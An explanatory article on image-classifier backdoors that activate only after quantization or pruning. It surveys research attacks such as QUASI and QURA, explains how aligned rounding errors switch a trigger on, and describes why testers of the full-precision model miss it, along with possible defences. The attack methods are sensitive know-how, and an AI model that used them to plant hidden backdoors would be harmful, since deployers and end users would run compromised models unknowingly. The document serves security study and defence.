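# Backdoors in image classifiers that appear only after quantization or other compression

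## What is a backdoor that appears only after compression?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in an image classifier during training. The classifier then gives any picture with a particular mark the label the attacker chose, and labels all other pictures correctly. An ordinary backdoor works in every copy of the network. In 2021, several research groups trained networks whose backdoor does nothing in the version the attacker publishes but starts working once someone compresses that version for a phone or another small device. The compression is mostly quantization, which converts a network's 32-bit floating-point numbers into integers of 8 or fewer bits.

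Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, trained a classifier on photographs of German traffic signs. The full-precision model, meaning the 32-bit version that an attacker would release, labeled 98.67% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The group then pasted a white square of 6 by 6 pixels into the corner of each 32-by-32 photograph. The model gave the attacker's chosen label to only 0.25% of these marked photographs, which is about what the ordinary mistakes of a classifier without a backdoor would produce. Next they converted the model to 8-bit integers (int8) with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running networks on phones and embedded devices, using the standard conversion and changing nothing else. The converted model labeled 98.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but it gave the attacker's label to 99.84% of the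 marked ones.

### The classifier and the ordinary backdoor

The networks in these experiments are convolutional classifiers, which pass an image, represented as a grid of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer has filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter slides across the layer's input, and at every position the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The results, called activations, form one channel per filter and feed the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, gives the direction of each step. Common networks of this kind have between a few million and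 a few tens of millions of weights, and nobody can tell from a list of them what the network will do with a given image.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the training data. They copied some of the training images, added a mark (the trigger) to the copies, gave the copies a false label (the target class), and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In one experiment, the network detected US traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target class was "speed limit". The backdoored network labeled 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network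 classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

A user who checks such a network on held-out images learns nothing about the backdoor, because those images do not carry the trigger. To detect the backdoor, the user has to search for it directly, for example by looking for a small pattern that makes the network assign images of every class to one class. With an ordinary backdoor, it makes little difference whether the user searches before or after quantization. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained ordinary backdoors for comparison with their own attack, and in one ResNet-18 the trigger worked on 98.3% of test images at 32 bits and 97.5% at 8 bits. With the 2021 attacks, the timing matters, because a correct test result for the released model no longer holds for the model on the device.

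### The four conditions

Write f for the full-precision model and g for the compressed model that the deployer, the person or company that puts the network on a device, makes from it. Let x be a clean image with true label y, let x′ be the same image with the trigger added, and let t be the target class. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, define the attacker's goal with four equations, which should hold for every image of the task:

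- f(x) = y: the full-precision model labels clean images correctly.
- g(x) = y: so does the compressed model.
- f(x′) = y: the full-precision model also labels triggered images correctly.
- g(x′) = t: the compressed model puts triggered images in the target class.

Under the two equations for clean images, measuring accuracy does not reveal the attack in either the released model or the compressed one. The equation f(x′) = y distinguishes this backdoor from an ordinary one, in which the released model already outputs t. It is also a strict requirement for stealth, because even a tester who knew the trigger and tried it on the full-precision model would see correct labels.

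All four equations constrain a single set of weights. The attacker publishes only f, and the deployer produces g by applying a fixed conversion rule to f. The task would be easy if the attacker could train f and g separately, but their weights differ only by rounding. However, rounding changes millions of weights at once, and an attacker who knows the rule can train f so that these small changes add up.

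Ma and colleagues wrote down the same four conditions for int8 models in TensorFlow Lite and called a backdoor dormant when the trigger fails to activate it in the full-precision model. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, call a backdoor quantization-conditioned if it is dormant at full precision and active after quantization. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, keep both the name and the equations. Tian and colleagues covered a slightly wider range of compression, since their g could also be a pruned model. Pruning compresses a network by removing weights or whole filters that count as unimportant under some rule, often based only on their size. The remaining weights keep their values, so f and g differ only in what was removed.

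### How int8 quantization works

TensorFlow Lite adopted a scheme from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. Two constants connect each real number r with an integer q:

r = S × (q − Z)

The scale S is the width of one step. The zero point Z is the integer that stands for the real number 0, which has to come out exactly because networks often pad the borders of images with zeros. To quantize a number, the converter applies the formula in reverse and clips the result to the range that the integers can hold:

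q = clip(round(r / S) + Z)

The arithmetic is even simpler for weights. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the current version of TensorFlow Lite, fixes their zero point at 0 and their range at −127 to 127.

Suppose the scale is 0.02 and a weight is 0.537. Dividing the weight by the scale gives 26.85, which rounds to 27. Multiplying 27 by 0.02 gives 0.54, so the rounding error is 0.003. Every other weight between 0.53 and 0.55 also becomes 27, so the original weight can't be recovered from the integer. The error is at most half a step, here 0.01, unless the weight is outside the range the integers can represent. With this scale that range is −2.54 to 2.54, so a weight of 3 would be clipped to 127 and read back as 2.54. Converters commonly avoid clipping by setting the scale from the largest weight present.

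This loss of detail makes the network smaller and faster. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, reported models a quarter of the original size that ran two to three times faster on ordinary processors. To run the network, the device multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations, adds up the products in a 32-bit integer and rescales the total to 8 bits for the next layer.

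A converter can use one scale for a whole layer (per-layer quantization) or a separate scale for each filter (per-channel quantization). Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 2.54, but one filter's weights all lie within ±0.04. With a shared scale of 0.02, every weight in that filter rounds to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. With its own scale of about 0.0003, the filter can use all 255 integers. When Krishnamoorthi quantized the weights of MobileNet-v1, a small network for phones, per-channel scales reduced its accuracy on the ImageNet photo benchmark from 70.9% to 70.4%, while a single scale and zero point per layer reduced it to 0.1%. ResNet-50, a much larger network, lost at most 0.2 points with either method. The choice also matters to an attacker because it determines where the boundaries between neighboring integers fall.

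Weights stay fixed after training, so the converter can compute their scales directly. Activations change with every image, so the deployer usually runs the model on a sample of images, called a calibration set, and derives the activations' scale and zero point from the resulting values. Krishnamoorthi found that about 100 mini-batches (small groups of images that a network processes together) are typically enough for the ranges to settle. Tian and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the training data for their standard tests. The deployer chooses these images, so part of g is outside the attacker's control.

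### Quantizing after training and during it

The procedure described so far, converting a finished model, is called post-training quantization. Nagel, Amjad and van Baalen (2021) describe it in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* as a "push-button approach" that needs no retraining or labeled data, and in most cases it gives close to floating-point accuracy at 8 bits. Accuracy is harder to preserve at lower bit widths. If 4-bit integers from −7 to 7 have to cover the same range of ±2.54, each step is about 0.36, and the weight of 0.537 reads back as 0.36, an error of about a third of its value.

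Quantization-aware training is the usual way to reduce the accuracy lost to rounding. Each time the network computes its outputs during training, the software rounds each weight and converts it straight back, so the loss is calculated with, for example, 0.54 instead of 0.537. The network therefore learns weights that tolerate rounding errors. Krishnamoorthi used this method to reduce the accuracy gap to floating point to about 1% at 8 bits. Networks with 4-bit weights lost 2% to 10%.

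Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. If training changes the weight from 0.537 to 0.538, the rounded value stays at 0.54 and the loss does not change, so gradient-based training stalls. The straight-through estimator gets around this by rounding in the forward pass but treating rounding as the identity when computing gradients, as if the output were equal to the input. (For values outside the clipping range, it sets the gradient to zero.) Training also keeps the unrounded weight in floating point and applies each update to that copy, so small updates can accumulate. When the stored weight rises from 0.537 past 0.55, the rounded value jumps from 0.54 to 0.56.

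In these attacks, the victim applies post-training quantization to a model that looks finished. Before that, the attackers in the work of Tian and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues train the model using techniques from quantization-aware training. They compute one loss on the full-precision model and another on a simulated quantized model, and use the straight-through estimator to get a gradient for the second loss. Engineers normally use that gradient to make the quantized model g behave like the full-precision model f, but the attacker uses it to train a model whose quantized version g responds to the trigger while f does not.

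### What the experiments measure

No trained network satisfies the four equations on every image, so researchers report percentages. Clean accuracy is the percentage of test images without a trigger that a model classifies correctly, and it measures how often f(x) = y and g(x) = y hold. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered test images that a model assigns to the target class. An attacker wants this rate to be as low as possible in the full-precision model and close to 100% in the compressed one.

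Research groups calculate the attack success rate differently, enough to mislead readers who compare their results. CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this research, has ten equally large classes, so one tenth of its test images already belong to the target class. A group that counts these images will report about 10% even for a model with no backdoor, because the model classifies them correctly. Hong and colleagues appear to count this way. They define the rate over all triggered test images, and their full-precision models score 9.2% (MobileNetV2) and 11.3% (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10. On a dataset with 200 classes, the baseline would be 0.5%, and two of their three networks there score 0.4%.

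Tian and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, so their floor is close to zero. Ma and colleagues do not say whether they do the same, but their full-precision CIFAR-10 models score between 0.50% and 0.81%, and an accurate classifier could not score that low if target-class images were included.

A rough correction makes the figures comparable. If triggered images of the target class keep their label, a CIFAR-10 rate that includes them can be corrected by subtracting 10 points and dividing by 0.9. The 11.3% for ResNet-18 becomes about 1.4%, which is practically dormant. Hong and colleagues also report 29.3% for a full-precision VGG-16, which falls only to about 21%. The trigger already worked on roughly one image in five before quantization, so the condition f(x′) = y held only in part. The correction hardly changes rates near 100%.

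Tian and colleagues add a third measure, triggered accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that get their true label. It directly measures how often f(x′) = y. For their VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it averaged 91.7% before quantization and 10.3% after. The tenth still labeled correctly are images from the target class, whose true label is the one the attacker chose.

Four datasets recur in these papers:

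- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of everyday objects and animals, 10,000 of them for testing.
- GTSRB, the German traffic-sign benchmark, has 43 classes, with 39,208 training and 12,630 test images that the researchers scale to 32 by 32 pixels.
- MNIST has 70,000 gray images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and networks reach over 99% on it with little effort.
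- Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels and is much the hardest of the four: the honest networks of Hong and colleagues reached between 42% and 58%.

All of these images are small compared with phone photos, and the triggers are squares that the researchers paste in digitally at the same spot, or nearly so, each time. The percentages therefore show how the networks behave under clean laboratory conditions, without the losses that distance, angle and lighting would add if the trigger were a sticker on a real sign.

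### The papers of 2021

Tian and colleagues were first, in April 2021, with attacks on pruning and on 8-bit quantization in PyTorch. In August, Ma and colleagues released their paper and code for TensorFlow Lite. They also tested their attack on PyTorch Mobile, the version of PyTorch for phones. They had tried to train the normal full-precision behavior and the quantized backdoor at the same time, but the results were unstable, so they switched to a two-stage attack. A later revision of their paper compares this method with work that appeared after August.

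Hong and colleagues followed in October with models that carry a backdoor for several bit widths, from 8 down to 4. Their paper includes two other attacks. One ruins the quantized model's accuracy, and the other makes it misclassify one chosen class or image. In December, Pan and colleagues presented an attack named QUASI at a computer security conference, in *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021). They report a success rate near 100% after normal quantization. They describe QUASI as the first backdoor specific to the quantized model, though the paper by Tian and colleagues had been public since the spring. They also warn about networks that users download already quantized, because they found almost no working way to inspect them.

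## Who compresses the model, and who checks it?

A phone or camera can send each picture to a server for classification or run the network itself. Sending pictures requires a connection, adds delay, and puts the user's data in someone else's hands. Ma and colleagues cite the delay and the loss of privacy as the reasons companies move networks onto the devices themselves (edge devices). But a trained network can take up a few hundred megabytes, while most of the small devices they have in mind have only a few megabytes of memory. Many of these devices run on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside appliances, drones and watches, and many microcontrollers have no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. A network almost has to use integers to run on such a chip.

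ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which occupy roughly 45 megabytes at 32 bits and 11 megabytes at 8 bits. Even the 8-bit version, which fits easily on a phone, is too large for a microcontroller with a few megabytes of memory. Most of the networks that the researchers attacked in 2021 therefore suit phones better than microcontrollers. The exception is MobileNetV2, which has only a few million weights.

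The deployer in this setting has little computing power or expertise, so it doesn't train a network from scratch. According to Ma and colleagues, the deployer either downloads a finished model from a public collection or pays another company to train one on images the deployer supplies. In both cases the deployer wants the full-precision model, because that leaves the choice of format open until the target device is known. The deployer then converts the model with a standard tool.

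### The conversion tools in 2021 and today

In 2021 the main tool was TensorFlow Lite, which offered three ways to quantize a finished model. Google's *Post-training quantization*, the current guide, still lists all three:

| Option | What changes | Calibration images | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic range | Weights become int8; the device converts activations as it runs | None | A quarter | CPU |
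| Full integer | Weights and activations become int8 | About 100 to 500 | A quarter | CPU, Edge TPU, microcontrollers |
| Float16 | Weights become 16-bit floating-point numbers | None | Half | CPU, GPU |

Ma and colleagues assumed that the victim picks full integer quantization, which saves the most memory and time and is the only one of the three options that suits integer-only hardware such as the Edge TPU, Google's accelerator chip for small devices. When TensorFlow (2019) introduced this option for trained models, it promoted the method as needing little data and losing little accuracy. With 100 calibration images, MobileNet-v1 lost 1% of its accuracy.

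Ma and colleagues call TensorFlow Lite the only product-ready framework of the time because PyTorch Mobile was still a beta release. This slightly understates PyTorch Mobile's readiness, since PyTorch described the beta as "already in wide scale production use". Their figure for TensorFlow Lite's reach, more than 4 billion mobile devices by 2020, also calls for some caution, because Google's *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024) reports only 2.7 billion devices and over 100,000 apps four years later.

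Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in September 2024. Existing packages keep working, but Google adds new features only to LiteRT. *TensorFlow 2.20 Sets the Stage for TensorFlow Lite's Deprecation* reports that the TensorFlow maintainers plan to drop the old module from future TensorFlow packages. Much of what matters to an attacker has stayed the same. The examples in Google's guide still call the converter that Ma and colleagues attacked, and Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *LiteRT*, confirm that Google has kept the .tflite file format. They also describe a one-step conversion from PyTorch, so models from TensorFlow and PyTorch can now end up in the same tool.

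PyTorch Mobile's developers no longer support it and direct users to ExecuTorch, which Meta introduced in 2023 and which is now part of PyTorch's core. PyTorch's *Quantization Overview* describes the typical ExecuTorch conversion as going from 32-bit floats to 8-bit integers. Each backend, the software layer for a particular kind of chip, has its own quantizer, with its own choice of bit widths and of per-layer or per-channel scales. An attacker who wants to anticipate the conversion now has more variants to consider than in 2021.

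Converting a trained model to int8, the procedure that the 2021 attacks exploited, remains standard for convolutional classifiers. Google calls integer-only models a common use case on microcontrollers and Edge TPUs. Qualcomm, whose processors run many Android phones, directs developers to LiteRT's dynamic-range and full-integer options. PyTorch's worked example for ExecuTorch quantizes a pre-trained MobileNetV2 using calibration samples. These guides show which methods the toolmakers support, not how often deployers use them. A phone with a GPU can also use float16.

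### Trainer, tester and deployer

Tian and colleagues describe three parties. A malicious trainer has full control over training and publishes a model in a public repository. A tester, either the repository's maintainer or an independent service, searches the model for backdoors with the best available detectors, but doesn't know that anyone will compress it. A deployer downloads the approved model, compresses it, measures its accuracy and ships it. The deployer doesn't test for backdoors, either because they trust the earlier test or because they don't know how to run one.

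The tester examines the uncompressed model, f, but customers run the compressed one, g. Nobody in this chain is careless by ordinary standards. Google advises users to check a quantized model's accuracy, and PyTorch suggests running task benchmarks or, more crudely, comparing the outputs before and after conversion. If the deployer uses ordinary images for these checks, a successfully backdoored model will pass them all.

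The attacker must also find an application that contains the compressed model and show it the trigger, a step that Tian and colleagues leave out of their experiments. They suggest that an attacker could track developers who buy the model, scan app stores for it, or persuade the makers of a particular application to use it.

This scenario's weak point is its assumption that someone tests the model for backdoors. Tian and colleagues concede that backdoor testing by repositories is "not commonplace today" and expect it to spread as more models appear and detection research matures. Without a tester, the attacker gains little from hiding the backdoor at full precision. An ordinary backdoor is easier to train and usually survives quantization, as Hong and colleagues found with their comparison models. Hiding it helps the attacker only if someone checks the full-precision model, either in testing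 or after an incident.

### Why would anyone check only the full-precision model?

Ma and colleagues assume no separate tester; the user who converts the model may inspect it first. They give three reasons why this user would inspect only the full-precision version.

Backdoor detectors are designed for floating-point models. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs a possible trigger by following gradients, which a .tflite file doesn't provide. To run it, the user would first have to read the integer weights and scales out of the file, match them to the network's architecture and simulate the integer arithmetic. MNTD detects backdoors from a network's raw outputs, but it wasn't trained on the outputs of int8 models, which are whole numbers between −128 and 127.

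Quantized models are harder to check for backdoors than full-precision ones, but it can be done. Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their quantized models, and it flagged some of them. A deployer who has the original network can also round each weight to its 8-bit value, convert it back, and load the result into the full-precision architecture. This produces a floating-point network with slightly altered weights, which any detector for such networks can examine. The activations remain unrounded, but that should matter little, because both Tian and colleagues and Ma and colleagues built their attacks on the rounding of weights alone. This method is harder for someone who downloads only a .tflite file, because they don't have the original network.

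The argument about speed has weakened the most over time. On the PC that Ma and colleagues used, the int8 model needed about 6 seconds per image, so one pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would have taken 83 hours. They avoided this with an emulator that stores each integer as a floating-point number (5 becomes 5.0) and does the same calculation on hardware that handles floats quickly. A pass then took about two minutes. They argue that ordinary users could not write such an emulator, since it has to reproduce the exact rules of a particular conversion.

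A tester, however, may not need even one pass over the training set, whereas an attacker needs many. At 6 seconds per image, 1,000 test images take an hour and 40 minutes. Detectors that optimize a candidate trigger for every class would take far longer, so the delay was a serious problem for them. The bottleneck was TensorFlow Lite's software on PCs. Ma and colleagues instead blame the PC's processor, which they describe as supporting floating-point rather than integer-only arithmetic. But PC processors handle integers well, and PyTorch already had int8 routines for them, which the same paper uses in another experiment. In today's ExecuTorch workflow, the user evaluates the quantized model in PyTorch before sending it to the device, though results on the device can differ slightly. Apple's *API Overview* describes a similar step in Apple's toolkit, where the prepared model already behaves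 like the compressed one.

The last argument is that one full-precision model can be quantized into N versions, in different formats for different devices, and checking them all takes N times as much work as checking the original. How much this matters depends on who does the checking. A company that ships one int8 model only has to inspect that model, but a repository has a much harder job because it can't know which tools, bit widths and calibration images thousands of strangers will use. The argument therefore supports Tian and colleagues' scenario, in which a central tester inspects models, better than Ma and colleagues', in which the user does.

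Ma and colleagues also describe the user somewhat inconsistently, as a person with few resources and little expertise who can nevertheless run research-grade detectors on a 32-bit network. Such a person might more plausibly check nothing. Both groups recommend testing the model in the form in which it will run. The obstacles they list make that inconvenient, but the habit of trusting an earlier test may do more than any of them to leave the compressed model untested.

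### What the trainer has to guess

An attacker who only trains the model does not control how it is compressed. Tian and colleagues assume that the deployer quantizes the model to 8 bits with PyTorch's built-in tool, and that the attacker knows this. The attacker may know that the calibration images come from the training set, but not which ones, or may know nothing about them. For pruning, the attacker has to anticipate how much of the network the deployer will remove. Tian and colleagues point out that the attacker can work this out from hardware limits, such as a protected memory area of 128 megabytes that the model has to fit into. Earlier applications from the same company can also reveal which tools it usually uses.

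Ma and colleagues assume the attacker has the same conversion toolkit as the victim, which is realistic because anyone can download it. The attacker can use it to convert the model during development and see the result. Hong and colleagues assume a supplier who alters a trained model before the user quantizes it. They also consider a weaker attacker, one of many participants in federated learning, where parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

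In practice, then, these attackers count on the model being compressed with default settings. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between an outsider, who can target only common settings, and an insider, who knows the quantizer in advance. A stranger who uploads a classifier to a repository is an outsider, while a company that trains a model under contract may be closer to an insider, since its client has good reason to tell it which device the model will run on.

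### QUASI: the attacker delivers the quantized model

An attacker who quantizes the model doesn't have to guess how users will do it. In *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains*, Pan and colleagues observe that quantizing a network well takes expert knowledge, and that many users prefer to download one that someone else has already quantized. In their attack, QUASI, the supplier publishes a quantized network with an active backdoor, while the backdoor in the full-precision original stays dormant.

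The clean original protects the supplier, even though the victim never runs it. If a customer notices that images with the trigger get the wrong label and suspects the supplier, the supplier can blame an accident of quantization, because the trigger does nothing in the full-precision model. The customer then has trouble proving otherwise.

The clean original gives its supplier only a limited alibi, because an investigator who obtains it can quantize it again by the same procedure and will find the same backdoor. It is hard to explain by chance why a small pattern would do nothing at 32 bits but make the network assign nearly every image to one class at 8 bits. The alibi works best against a customer who tests the original, finds it clean and investigates no further.

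Pan and colleagues report a success rate near 100%, but Ma and colleagues cite a worst case of 82.0%, for a VGG-13 network on DermaMNIST, a set of small images of skin lesions. Ma and colleagues also say QUASI's training objective is similar to that of Tian and colleagues, which trains the normal and backdoored behavior together. They note that Pan and colleagues did not test QUASI on a commercial framework.

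### QURA: the attacker controls the rounding

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, consider an attacker who has no role in training. The deployer has a clean full-precision model and gives it, with a small calibration set, to a conversion service or an open-source tool. The attacker has tampered with the code that rounds the weights. The attacker could be a dishonest service provider, an employee with access to the code, or someone who has published a malicious package under a familiar-looking name.

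The tampered converter can round each weight up or down, rather than always to the nearest integer. The earlier weight of 0.537, which normally becomes 27, may become 26 and read back as 0.52. The network can tolerate many such rounding choices, and QURA selects a combination that creates a backdoor.

The code first computes a trigger by adjusting a small patch until it pushes the calibration images as far as possible toward the target class. Then, layer by layer, it estimates which rounding direction for each weight would help the backdoor and which would preserve clean accuracy. If both are the same, it locks in that direction. If they conflict, it favors the backdoor only for a small share of weights, those expected to help the backdoor most while reducing accuracy least. For the image classifiers, this share was 3% of the conflicting weights at 4 bits and 20% at 8 bits. The code then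 chooses the remaining directions to keep the layer's outputs on clean images close to the original ones, and in the last layer it also optimizes directly for the target class. For CIFAR-10, the procedure used 512 unlabeled images.

The results depend heavily on the bit width. At 4 bits on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 87.8% for ResNet-18 and 99.9% for VGG-16, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of a normal 4-bit conversion. At 8 bits the success rates fell to 35.1% and 61.3%, and ResNet-18 lost about three points of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet the attack success rate for the 8-bit ResNet-18 reached 95.3%, but accuracy dropped from 53.4% to 20.5%, which any deployer would notice. The attack is harder at 8 bits because the rounding steps are smaller, so the attacker can change each weight less. With the 4-bit scale from the earlier example, the weight of 0.537 can become either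 0.36 or 0.73, while at 8 bits the choice is between 0.52 and 0.54.

Vision transformers, a newer type of image network not built from convolutional filters, were more vulnerable, with success rates of at least 98% at both bit widths. But in one of those experiments, on Tiny ImageNet, the optimized patch already sent 30.9% of images to the target class in the clean full-precision model. In general, much of the attack's success depends on the optimized patch. With a plain trigger of the same size, the success rate for the 4-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was only 3.3%. Since the code computes the patch during the conversion, an attacker outside the service also needs a way to retrieve it.

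Chen and colleagues summarize their results as nearly 100% in most cases. That summary is fair for the transformers and much of the 4-bit work, but not for convolutional classifiers at 8 bits, the main focus of the 2021 papers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and argue that large language models and the smallest microcontrollers increasingly require 4 bits.

Because the original model is clean in a QURA attack, the deployer can also compare the quantized model against it. Chen and colleagues suggest examining the differences between the original and quantized weights for suspicious patterns. If the tool is supposed to round to the nearest integer, any unclipped weight that has moved by more than half a step is a sign of tampering. The check is harder with newer converters that choose rounding directions to preserve accuracy, because their untampered output also contains such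 weights.

The following table sets out what each attacker must know or control.

| Attacker | Training | Data | Conversion tool | Bit width | Calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Full control | Training set | Knows the standard PyTorch tool | Assumes 8 | Knows their source at most |
| Ma and colleagues | Full control | Training set, sometimes from the client | Knows it and can run it | Assumes 8 | Needs no knowledge |
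| Hong and colleagues | Retrains a finished model | Images for retraining | Simulates the conversion | Prepares for 8 down to 4 | No control |
| Pan and colleagues (QUASI) | Full control | Own choice | Does the conversion | Own choice | Own choice |
| Chen and colleagues (QURA) | None | No training data | Controls the rounding code | Tested at 4 and 8 | Code adds the trigger to the deployer's images |

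### Google's reply, and the question of real cases

Ma and colleagues reported their attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team. They say the team confirmed that tuning TensorFlow Lite could not fix the problem, because it comes from the general design of post-training quantization, not Google's implementation. The researchers also informed Facebook's PyTorch team, but mention no reply.

Google's answer is reasonable but incomplete. The converter worked exactly as documented, and any tool that rounds weights by a public, predictable rule gives attackers the same opportunity. But toolmakers may still be able to make these attacks less effective. Chen and colleagues note that later defenders weakened such attacks by modifying the quantization algorithm, and Ma and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion could disrupt their own backdoor. Either defense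 would require changing the conversion procedure rather than just adjusting a setting.

None of these papers documents a case outside the laboratory in which compression activated a hidden backdoor. Chen and colleagues cite three real incidents to make their scenario plausible: a Python supply-chain attack that affected over 170,000 users, a 2019 lawsuit accusing Tencent Cloud of deliberately degrading a startup's model, and an intern at ByteDance who allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system in 2024. These incidents are evidence that people tamper with software packages and perhaps AI systems, but none involved a quantization backdoor. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, since a deployer who never tests the converted model would probably not discover a backdoor.

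## How can rounding switch on a backdoor?

Converting a clean network to 8 bits makes almost no noticeable difference. Hong and colleagues trained eight clean networks, four architectures on CIFAR-10 and the same four on Tiny ImageNet, and none lost more than 0.7 points of accuracy at 8 bits. Their clean ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 scored 93.6% both before and after conversion, but the same conversion raised the attack success rate of their backdoored ResNet-18 from 11.3% to 99.2%. Rounding moved each weight by at most half a step in both networks, so the difference comes from the direction of the individual errors rather than their size. In a clean network, the errors point up and down more or less at random and mostly cancel. An attacker can arrange them so that they add up when the trigger is in the picture and cancel when it isn't.

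### Many models, one quantized version

At the earlier scale of 0.02, all weights between 0.53 and 0.55 round to the integer 27. For a network with two weights, the values that round to the same pair of integers fill a square. For three weights they fill a cube, and for ResNet-18 they fill a box with about 11 million dimensions that is one step wide in every dimension. All full-precision models inside the box convert to the same integer weights, which represent the point at its center.

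This gives the trainer a choice that honest training never uses. If the center of a box is a backdoored network, the trainer can look inside the same box for a model that ignores the trigger and publish that one. The deployer's converter then moves the weights to the center. (The two-stage attack of Ma and colleagues does this almost literally, with a projection step that puts any straying weight back into its interval.)

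Even a box this narrow can hold two networks that behave differently, because distance adds up over dimensions. A corner of the box is half a step from the center along each of 11 million axes, so the straight-line distance between them is about 3,300 half-steps.

The models in a box share a quantized version only if the converter also gives them the same scales. In the common symmetric scheme, as *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) writes it, the scale for b bits is

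s = max|θ| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where max|θ| is the largest absolute weight. At 8 bits the divisor is 127. Suppose the largest weight in a layer grows from 2.54 to 2.60. The scale rises from 0.02 to about 0.0205, and the weight of 0.537 now becomes 26 instead of 27, although nobody touched it. A trainer who wants to stay in one box therefore has to hold the largest weight of each layer (or of each filter, with per-channel scales) in place. The scales of the activations can still differ a little from model to model.

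### Errors that add up

In a hypothetical example, one sum inside a network has 100 weights, a scale of 0.01 and activations that all equal 1. Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005 in either direction.

If the rounding errors are random and spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, each has a standard deviation of 0.01/√12, or about 0.003. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. For 100 weights, it is ten times that of a single error, or about 0.03. If all the errors shift the sum in the same direction, they can change it by up to 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, about 17 times as much.

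The gap between the effects of random and aligned errors widens with the number of weights. Each filter in the last layers of ResNet-18 has 4,608 weights. At the same scale, random errors would shift the sum by about 0.2, and fully aligned ones by up to 23. An attacker can't align all of the errors, because the same weights are also needed to recognize cats and trucks. But a slight alignment is enough. If the errors average a tenth of a step in the direction the attacker wants, the sum moves by 4.6.

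A scale of 0.01 is plausible for a real network, though somewhat coarse. Hong and colleagues found that the parameters of their ResNet-18 ranged from −0.63 to 1.19, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The layer containing the largest value would get a scale of about 0.009, and layers with smaller maxima would get smaller scales. The attacked models had almost the same distribution of parameters as the clean one, as expected if the attack makes many small changes rather than a few large ones.

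### Why clean images keep their labels

An error in a weight has no fixed effect on the sum, because the network multiplies it by an activation. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the rounding errors and a₁, a₂ and so on the activations, the sum shifts by

e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + eₙaₙ

The rounding errors are the same for every image, so their effect on the sum depends on the activations. In the same illustration, suppose all 100 activations equal 1 on a clean image, and the trigger raises 50 of them to 2 and lowers the other 50 to 0. The attacker arranges errors of +0.005 on the weights for the 50 activations that rise and −0.005 on the rest. On the clean image, the errors cancel (0.25 − 0.25 = 0). On the triggered image, the positive errors are multiplied by 2 and the negative ones by 0, so the sum shifts by 50 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.5.

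Real activations are much messier, but in a filter with thousands of weights, the attacker can choose from many patterns of rounding errors that have little effect on ordinary images. The shifted sum then becomes an input to the next layer, whose rounding errors can add to the effect.

Chen and colleagues tested this idea directly before they built QURA, their attack through a tampered converter. They took a clean ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and chose the rounding direction of each weight so as to minimize

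‖WX − ŴX‖² − α‖WXₜ − ŴXₜ‖²

Here W and Ŵ are a layer's weights before and after rounding, X is its input from clean images, and Xₜ is its input from the same images with the trigger, a white square in the corner. The formula favors rounding that keeps the layer's output unchanged on clean images but changes it on triggered ones. With α = 0.05, the 4-bit network was much less accurate on triggered images than on clean ones, and the gap was smaller at 8 bits.

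Choosing the rounding directions is enough, without any training, to make a network treat triggered images differently. This attack is weak at 8 bits, where the 2021 attacks succeeded almost perfectly, because a tampered converter can only round each weight up or down, while a trainer can choose both the full-precision weights and the integers they round to.

### Could chance do the same?

Hong and colleagues tested whether a crude method, adding random noise to the weights, would produce a similar gap in accuracy between a model and its quantized version. They did this 40 times to an AlexNet (an older convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, using noise with the same mean and standard deviation as in their own accuracy-destroying attack. Quantization then lowered the noisy networks' accuracy by 0 to 13 points. After the deliberate attack, 8-bit quantization lowered an AlexNet's accuracy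 from 81.2% to 22.3%.

They also trained ordinary backdoors into 40 AlexNets started from different random seeds. Quantization changed their attack success rates by 7 to 12 points, and by 9.6 on average. In an AlexNet with the quantization-conditioned backdoor, quantization raised the rate by 86 points, from 9.6% to 95.9%.

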